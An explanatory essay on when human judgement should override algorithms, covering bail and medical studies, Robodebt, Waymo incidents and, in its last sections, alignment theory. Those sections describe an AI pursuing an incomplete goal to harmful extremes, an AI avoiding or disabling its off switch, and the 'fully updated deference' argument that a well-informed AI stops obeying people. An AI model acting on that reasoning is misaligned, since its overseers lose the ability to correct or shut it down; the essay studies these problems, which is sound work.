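Some people catch exceptions that an algorithm misses, but this is a poor argument for letting every judge override it. A court that wanted to keep only the judges who override it well could not choose them by seniority, and would have to track how their decisions turned out. Those judges' advantage might also shrink if the court recorded more facts, such as drug problems and the ability to pay, although a defendant might still tell a judge things that no form covers.

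Results elsewhere are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse staff, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

There is good evidence that exceptions are common in bail cases. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted large sets of simple decision trees to each magistrate's decisions, then looked for decisions that none of the good trees could predict. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

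The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved an error in the data or information the data lacked, either charges from outside the county or some detail the magistrate had mentioned. These look very much like broken-leg cases. The study cannot show whether the magistrates responded well to them, because it did not follow what happened to the defendants.

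### Recht's reply to Meehl

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts Meehl's evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game". He argues that if everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score on a fixed set of data, a statistical rule will be best almost by definition.

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. Let *x* be the data on a borrower, and let *y* be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. Let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Someone who knows only *x* has no basis for treating two borrowers with the same *x* differently, so we can sort the borrowers into groups with identical data. If a group contains *n*(*x*) of the *N* borrowers, and a fraction *q*(*x*) of them repay, then

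average penalty = sum over all groups of (*n*(*x*)/*N*) × [*q*(*x*) *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*(*x*)) *S*(*p*(*x*), 0)].

Each pair of square brackets contains the prediction for only one group, so finding the best prediction for each group separately gives the lowest total. Once the bank has chosen the penalty, that prediction depends only on *q*(*x*), the share of the group who repay. The best possible predictor is therefore a table of rates.

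If predictions are scored by squared error, as forecasts often are, the best prediction is *q*(*x*) itself. Suppose 150 of 200 borrowers with the same record repay, so *q*(*x*) is 75%. A loan officer who knows only the record and predicts 90% for some of them and 60% for others is adding noise to that 75%. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of score determines which method is best.

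The proof shows which rule would have been best once all the outcomes are known. A real formula relies on past rates, which may have changed. The data may also be so detailed that hardly any two people share the same *x*. Recht says statistical rules need careful upkeep, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years.

The proof also does not cover the broken leg, which is not part of *x*. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had more information than the formula used, so the mathematics did not rule out their outperforming it. They failed to do so, an empirical finding that reflects worse on human judgement than the phrase "a rigged game" suggests.

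An expert's warnings can become part of the data, and then the proof applies again. Let *h* record whether the expert has said that this case is different. The best rule is then a table of rates for each combination of *x* and *h*, which gives the expert's warnings as much weight as their past accuracy justifies. The expert informs the decision but doesn't make it, like the nurse whose worries an AI treats as evidence.

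Recht worries mainly about the step before any counting, when someone has to turn a situation into a multiple-choice question with machine-readable data. A machine can outperform people only after that. His book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) applies the point to mathematical optimisation in general. BCG Henderson Institute's interview *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht* gives the example of a diet mathematically optimised to provide the necessary nutrients at the lowest cost. It consisted of flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk, because nobody had written down everything else that people want from food.

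Kun's (2026) mixed review summarises Recht's book as arguing that optimisation suits problems with a clear, measurable and stable goal that the people affected accept as good enough. Kun largely agrees, but complains that most of the failures Recht describes could have happened with pencil and paper. He also thinks Recht never properly explains the alternatives, although the book suggests that experts know things in ways that are hard to capture scientifically. This gap is serious if the book is meant to support keeping experts in charge, because the studies Meehl collected tested this kind of expertise.

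### What an average hides from the person it describes

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to statistical prediction in 1942. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that the delinquent will or won't reoffend for reasons of his own, and that someone who knew all of those reasons could predict which. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar argument in 1952 by saying that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from past patients either.

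Hill's point refutes the claim that statistics never apply to individuals. But Allport was right that the 80% describes a group, and the group depends on what somebody chose to record. The same young man might belong to a group in which 80% reoffend if his file mentions his parents, and to one in which 30% do if it mentions his job instead. Both figures could be correct. An average score would not show whether the file contained the facts that mattered in his case.

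Recht adds that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average effect. This is true, but it doesn't mean they would be better off with a human decision-maker, because the outcome would then depend a lot on which human they got.

Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Even with an individual hearing, a young defendant's result would have depended more on whether the stricter of the two heard the case than on anything said there.

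### Testing whether experts know something extra

The economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023) show in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* that a doctor who can see the patient doesn't necessarily do better than a guideline written for everyone. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. Doctors might cure everybody if they always chose a treatment that worked, where there was one, but might cure only 10% if they always chose the wrong one. We therefore can't learn from trials of the two treatments alone whether free choice would beat a rule of giving everyone A. We also need to know how well doctors use what they see.

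One way to find out is to look at patients who have the same values for everything a formula includes. Alur, Laine and colleagues did this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) with 3,617 emergency patients who had bleeding in the gut. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a risk score based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

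The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts. In some pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two later needed urgent treatment or had another bad outcome. The researchers then imagined swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine facts, swaps should help about as often as they hurt. Among 1,000 matched pairs, swapping would have made things worse in 42 and better in 2, so the doctors clearly knew something that the score left out.

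Yet the doctors' decisions were not better overall. They admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 0 also caught 99% and was right 53% of the time. Admitting only those with a score above 2 caught 97% and was right 66% of the time. So a doctor can have information that no formula based on the same nine facts could replace, and still make decisions no better than a simple formula's. Someone could also add blood thinner use to the score.

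A later study, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The radiologists had no information that the algorithms lacked, and on average they did no better. But among the 148 of 500 images that all eight algorithms classified as showing a collapse, the radiologists could still distinguish some patients who had one from those who didn't.

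The published rates imply that 106 of those 148 patients had a collapsed lung, judging by a majority vote of five other radiologists. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 who did not have one, but missed 17 of the 106 who did. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 patients, and each algorithm about 106. Alur and colleagues prefer a measure of correlation, which gives the radiologist a much larger advantage because the algorithms gave every patient in the group the same answer. The radiologist's opinion still contained information that the algorithms had missed. Whether a hospital should act on it depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm.

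### People and AI deciding together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Teams tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are old by now, but the reason for the losses isn't specific to them. If people and AI make different mistakes, a team should in principle beat either alone, but people have to know when to trust the AI, and often they don't.

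An AI's advice can also change the judgement of the person meant to check it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if the release goes badly.

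Even a well-informed and independent expert may have nothing useful to add. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that knowing more is valuable only when it changes what someone does. Suppose an AI puts the chance that a patient is ill at 30%, and a radiologist's opinion would move it to 60% with probability 0.4 and to 10% with probability 0.6. If missing an illness and treating a healthy patient are equally bad, the hospital should treat whenever the chance is above 50%. Without the radiologist it would not treat. When the radiologist's opinion raises the chance to 60%, switching to treatment makes the decision right 60% of the time instead of 40%. The value of asking is therefore

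0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08,

or eight more correct decisions per 100 patients. Now suppose that treating a healthy patient is five times as bad as missing an illness. The hospital should then treat only above 5/6, or about 83%. Neither of the radiologist's possible opinions would get it there, so asking is worth nothing, although the radiologist knows exactly as much as before.

Shah and colleagues tested this with five radiologists, five conditions and 500 X-rays. They looked at the tenth of cases in which a radiologist disagreed most with the AI, and estimated how often the disagreement would have made no difference to the best decision:

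| Relative cost of mistakes | Treat if chance of illness exceeds | Disagreements that change nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 1/2 | 11.2% |
| Missed illness five times as bad | 1/6 | 28.3% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | 97.4% |

A hospital that sends the most disputed cases to a radiologist could thus waste nearly all of the radiologist's time. It would do better to send cases in which the answer might change the treatment. For the omission argument, the result means that a case is not necessarily an edge case just because a person knows a detail that the model left out, even one relevant to the prediction.

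The calculation assumes a fixed list of actions, but people can also help by thinking of something that isn't on the list. The better bail judges, for example, were more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or counselling to a release instead of demanding money.

Another way to improve overrides is to limit how many each decision-maker gets. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can override the usual priority rule only a few times to move a household from an emergency shelter to scarce transitional housing. The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is larger than the gain that would probably come from saving it for later. That means waiting if most gains are small but a few are very large, and using the overrides early if the gains are all similar.

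In records from St. Louis, caseworkers overrode the formula more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing could explain that. A limit on overrides might well have helped the professor's friend, who would presumably have given up overrides based on hunches before those based on clear exceptions, such as a broken leg. But a limit would do harm in a year when exceptions were unusually common.

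Choosing who should be allowed to override a formula, or how much weight to give their warnings, requires a record of how their past overrides turned out. By a standard statistical calculation, about 200 overrides are needed for a good chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. A person who overrides the formula once in 50 cases would have to see about 10,000 cases to build that record. A busy court can collect that many cases, but an officer watching for missiles may never face a real attack, so nobody can learn from experience whether that officer's judgement is better than the warning system's.

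## How automated systems behave when a situation was not foreseen

People often misjudge which cases are exceptions, but that doesn't mean a machine will handle exceptions well with nobody there to step in. The most direct evidence comes from systems that already act without a person present.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency pursued hundreds of thousands of people for benefits it had supposedly overpaid them, under a largely automated scheme known as Robodebt. A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the agency relied on tax records that gave total earnings over a longer period, often a year. Unless the person supplied payslips or similar proof, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

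Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits only for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging gives

(13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 every time she claimed. To simplify the real rules, say that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The software would conclude that she was overpaid by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425 a fortnight, and would bill her for 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. In fact she owes nothing.

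The average correctly describes her year, but the software treated it as her actual income in particular fortnights. This can produce a false debt for anyone whose work starts, stops or varies, as it often does for people who need benefits.

When he approved a settlement in *Prygodzicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

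Part of the problem was missing information. A yearly total of A$26,000 fits both the woman who lost her job and someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, so neither a person nor a program could tell them apart from the total alone. A better system would have compared earnings fortnight by fortnight, which is easier now that Australian employers report wages to the tax office each payday. It could also have treated a mismatch as a reason to contact the employer, as the agency's staff had often done before the scheme.

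But better software would not have solved the whole problem, because officials had already ignored people's warnings about the flaw and could have ignored one from an AI too. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain that the scheme was raising false debts. That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the ruling, and it continued the scheme.

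Robodebt is mixed evidence for human judgement. Some people recognised the error, but others had designed the rule and defended it for years. The agency stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed. The claimants had the missing detail all along, but they needed someone with the power to stop the scheme. A machine in charge of benefits would also need a way for a claimant's objection to stop a bad rule, whether or not a person decides on the objection.

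### How a driverless taxi gets help

Officials wrote Robodebt's rule by hand, but nobody could write a rule for everything that happens on a street, so driverless taxis rely heavily on learned models. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 4,000 of these taxis in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

When Waymo's driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) explains that these agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

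So if the agent and the car's software conflict, the car follows its software. But agents have more influence than this suggests, because a car that has requested permission to cross a junction waits there until someone responds. It is hard to find out how much the cars depend on these responses. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that he asked seven companies how often their staff intervene and all seven refused to tell him.

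The cars' average safety record is very good. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities, covering 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with the federal government, so other researchers can check them. The human injury rate is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. The human figures leave out freeways.

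If the standard is doing better than people on average, the cars in this record meet it comfortably. But remote staff support these cars, and the record counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car breaks the law without hitting anything.

### A power cut across a third of a city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, and the cars treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. This precaution dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller outages.

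At about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive faster than the agents could answer them, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

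The engineers had planned for a dark traffic light but not for so many at once. One agent can handle 43 cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time, and a power cut makes them all need it together. Stanford CIS, an internet research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Such a jam is hard to clear if the software and staff treat each car as independent.

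Waymo responded by making its cars less dependent on people. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and an alert goes off if questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) quotes an executive who drew a similar lesson, that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" when no answer has come. California has meanwhile given officials a different kind of control, which they can use without knowing anything about the individual cars. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave or stay out of an area when officials close it to them in an emergency.

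### School buses and closed lanes

A federal inquiry into Waymo began after a news report that one of its cars had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In Texas, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports. In December Waymo issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars.

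On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a bus with flashing red lights and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

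This incident is nearly the opposite of what the omission argument predicts. The car referred the right question to a remote agent, who answered it incorrectly. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The agent was a thousand miles away, and someone at the roadside might have answered correctly, but the drivers of the other five vehicles were there and did no better.

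Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus again on 25 March, after the recall.

Problems in freeway construction zones have been even harder to fix. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars had driven into closed lanes, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars. According to the regulator, as reported in American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), the software either failed to detect the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. If the software misses the signs, nothing prompts a request for help, because its model represents the road as open. More sensors would not fix the other failure, in which the software detects the signs but weighs them badly against another hazard.

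Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

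By then construction zones were no longer unforeseen, since Waymo had known about the problem for six months. To repair its own model, an AI would have to discover what the model leaves out and then make a repair that works. In this case, a large team of engineers had not made a working repair at the first attempt.

### Whether the cars need less help than before

California's regulator collects figures on stops in which remote staff help a car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 of these stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Over the same period, collisions fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. The cars seem to have become safer while still needing help as often as before.

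If that rate held everywhere, Waymo's cars, which were driving four million miles a week in February, would make about 117 such stops an hour, or fewer than two for each agent on duty. This explains how so few agents can support the fleet on an ordinary day.

Two quarters are too short to establish a trend, and the flat rate may hide progress. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a service that had reached 15 US cities by August and kept encountering situations its cars were not prepared for. If the cars need less help on familiar streets but the company keeps adding new streets, the average could stay the same. Waymo has also told the regulator that it cannot always be sure a car needed the help it received.

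The number of requests is an imperfect measure of dependence, because a car may request information and still select its own action. More useful figures would be how often an agent's answer changed what the car did and how often the change was an improvement, but no company has published them. The January school bus incident would count as a change for the worse.

### Looking for surprises in advance

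Engineers try to find edge cases before the public encounters them. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2026) surveys the methods, which either search recorded data for unusual patterns or ask experts what might go wrong. Searching recorded data cannot reveal something that has only just appeared. The paper gives the example of e-scooters, which quickly became common after they first appeared on the streets.

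Brian Cantwell Smith's objection to simulated tests was that designers who forget something in the program will forget it in the simulator too. One answer is to avoid relying on the designers to think up the tests. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one language model to invent difficult situations for a robot and a second to criticise them. A simulator then runs the scenarios, and the results guide the next batch. Hodge and colleagues want this done before a system goes into use, because once AI has replaced people "we can no longer rely on a suitably qualified human" to respond safely to something unusual.

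A language model is trained on accounts of far more mishaps than any one team of engineers has read about, so it may well suggest some they would have missed. But a simulator can test those suggestions only if it can represent them. For example, a simulator that models only obstacles on a floor cannot show what happens when the floor is wet unless someone adds wet floors to it.

### Knowing when to stop guessing

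General-purpose AI models have much broader knowledge than driving software, so fewer situations may fall outside what they cover. When one does, the system should at least recognise this. A language model that lacks a fact can report that, or it can present a guess as the answer.

An invented example shows why declining to answer instead of guessing can matter more than accuracy. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 120 wrongly, and declines the other 80. A second model answers 700 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 285. The first model is more accurate, but about 13% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 2% of the second model's, and nothing indicates which ones are wrong.

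Whether an automated system should guess depends on the stakes. Guessing is always worthwhile in a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, but in most decisions about benefits or traffic, a mistake has consequences.

The omission argument is about cases that a system's model does not fit. A system that recognises such a case can look again, ask someone or fall back on a cautious default, while one that guesses will go ahead as if nothing were wrong. If a person is in reserve, the system mostly needs to recognise the problem and hand the case over. Under full replacement, it also needs a safe action it can take by itself. Stopping when in doubt is usually safe for a driverless taxi, but in San Francisco the stopped cars made the problem worse.

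Declining a factual question is also the easier kind of restraint, because the question itself identifies the missing information, such as a date the model never learned. The cars that missed the closure signs had no such cue, and neither did the Thule warning system when it mistook the moon for missiles. A low guessing rate is a good sign, but it does not show that a system would detect that its categories are wrong.

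### How much of this applies to a superintelligent AI

None of these systems is superintelligent, so their failures do not show the limits of what a superintelligent AI could do. Such an AI would presumably notice a closure sign, and it might have foreseen that a power cut would overwhelm 70 agents. These cases do not come close to proving that some situation must defeat every machine.

But greater capability alone would not remove some of the faults. Robodebt continued because the people in charge did not act on what others told them, and people could ignore a more capable system's advice too. Training that rewards right answers and never penalises wrong ones encourages a model to guess, however capable it is. A superintelligent AI would have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but how it handled those gaps could still depend on how its developers had trained it.

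A good record would not settle the matter either because, like success at long tasks, it guarantees little knowledge of rare events. Suppose a certain kind of failure has a small probability *p* of happening in any given mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is 3. So if Waymo's cars had gone 271 million miles without a particular failure, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 90 million miles. At February's mileage, a failure that rare could still happen every five or six months. With 20,000 cars, each driving as much as before, it could happen every three or four weeks.

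Even this assumes that the cars stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The problem would be much worse for an AI that continually rewrote its own model. For a decision like the one at Thule, which may come once or never, *n* would be close to zero however intelligent the system was.

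## Whether decisions about what people want can be handed over

The warning system at Thule had an incomplete model of the facts. A machine can also have an incomplete model of its purpose, as the healthcare algorithm did when it used cost to measure need. A more capable machine usually makes fewer factual mistakes, but it can do more harm if its goal is incomplete.

### When a goal leaves something out

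Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when pursuing an incomplete goal must end badly. In their model, a person values several things, and an AI pursues a goal that mentions only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- More of each thing is always better for the person, and more of each thing in the goal always raises the AI's score.
- The things compete for limited resources, so past some point the AI can increase one only by reducing another.
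- Extreme trade-offs are never worth it. Pushing any one thing far enough up or down leads to a result that is either impossible or very bad.
- At least one omitted thing can fall a very long way.
- The goal never changes, and the AI keeps raising its score as far as it can.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but they can hardly measure the well-being of the community. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens. Let *r* be revenue and *w* be well-being, where zero is only a reference level and either can be negative. Users' attention is limited, so *r* + *w* can be at most 4. The total value to the designers is

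2 − 2^(−*r*) − 2^(−*w*),

which makes each extra unit of either good worth half as much as the one before. The AI's goal mentions only revenue.

| Revenue (*r*) | Well-being (*w*) | Total value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The AI starts in the top row, and for a while it does what its designers hoped. But its goal does not distinguish the best row from the others, so it continues down the table. A weak AI that got stuck at 2 units of revenue would serve its designers better than a strong one that reached 8. Giving the AI more resources would not help, because it would use them to increase revenue too.

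Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles into a stable state, every good omitted from its goal ends up at its minimum. How bad that is depends on the minimum. If well-being could not fall below 1, the AI would stop at a total value of 1.38, which is better than where it started. The harm is unlimited only in the sense that any given level of harm is possible if the minimum is low enough. The theorem doesn't cover goals with a stopping point, such as "earn 2 units of revenue", though someone would have to know that 2 was the right number.

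One remedy is to forbid the AI from changing anything its goal omits. In the example, that would keep well-being at 4 but allow no revenue. It is also hard to protect things nobody has thought to list. The other remedy is for a person to keep revising the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if the person includes the things that currently matter most and updates the list as priorities shift. The AI must also avoid wasting resources and change the world slowly enough for the person to react. A recommendation system might not meet that last condition if it makes hourly changes to what people see and the effect on their well-being takes a year to appear.

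The person in this proof notices that the goal has become wrong, which is different from supplying a missing fact. But the proof requires only a reviewer who can see what is happening and knows what people value. An AI that had learned enough about people's values might also be able to revise the goal.

### How people cope with incomplete instructions

People often work from incomplete instructions without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's goal to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side should do and receive in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model relies on the same idea. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*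 (2025) applies it to language models, which can produce too many different outputs for anyone to assign each one the right reward.

Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, because the room contained none when the parties signed it. If a vase later appears in the way, the worker will walk around it. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it, and she would probably feel bad about it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a contract works because law and custom add unwritten terms to it, and that a robot will need some way to consult similar sources.

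They don't think engineers can do this by giving the robot a fixed list of human values. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, knocking over the vase may be right. But if the patients consider the vase sacred, knocking it over may be wrong again.

A robot that used a modern language model would probably avoid an ordinary vase. But such models sometimes apply an instruction too literally, as they did when the flour cost one cent too much. Developers can also make things worse by rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. Economists have long pointed out that paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect what tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, and a weaker reward for the measurable part of an AI's task may also produce better results overall.

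### The off-switch game

An AI that isn't sure what someone wants can ask before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has a reason to ask. The AI in the paper is considering an action and has three options. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

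Suppose the AI estimates that the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the AI acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4.

If it waits for a person who never makes a mistake, the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The average result is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

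The AI therefore does better by its own standard if it leaves the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for cases where the AI is unsure whether its action is good and the person always chooses correctly. The AI benefits because the person's choice depends on the quality of the action. Waiting to see whether lightning strikes would not help the AI, since lightning is no more likely to stop a bad action than a good one.

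Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, they will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. The average result of waiting becomes

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−2) × *e* = 1.2 − 2*e*.

This beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The same calculation for a more confident AI gives stricter limits:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an unerring person | Waiting pays if the person's error rate is below |
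|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 5% |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1% |

The limit always equals the AI's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. So when good and bad actions matter equally, the AI should let a person decide only if the person would make fewer mistakes than the AI would. Some people can't meet that standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm would not have met the standard either.

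An AI has more reason to wait for a person's decision when its action could do much more harm than good. Suppose the AI is 99% confident that its action is worth +2, but there is a 1% chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is then worth 0.98 on average, and waiting is worth 1.98 − 2.98*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate. Waiting is better as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time, compared with 1% when the possible gain and loss are equal. An AI that cares about a rare disaster therefore has reason to accept help even from someone who is often wrong, provided that person can recognise the disaster.

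In the table, every mistake is equally likely, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly err when little depends on the choice, which would also favour waiting. People can also err when a lot depends on the choice, for example when an officer has only seconds to judge a missile warning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI might have. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the AI knows things about the situation that the person doesn't, it may do best to avoid being switched off, even if the person reasons perfectly.

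Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI less certain than its evidence justifies. It would then wait more often, but it would be less useful because it would also wait when it had good reason to act.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what the person wants only by letting them decide. A real AI could also read what people have written, watch what they do and ask them questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI might disable its off switch, gather the information in these other ways and make the decision itself.

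Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI might defer to people at first because they know more than it does about what they want. But by its own standard, it would do even better to learn what they know. Once it had learned everything it could from them, their decisions would give it no new information, and it would have no reason to obey them. In the terms of the table, its confidence would keep rising until no human error rate was low enough for it to defer.

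So in this model human judgement is valuable only *instrumentally*, for the better results it produces. That value shrinks as the AI's model of people improves. The same applies to the judgement of the nurse whose worries an AI treats as evidence, since the AI may eventually learn to notice what she notices.

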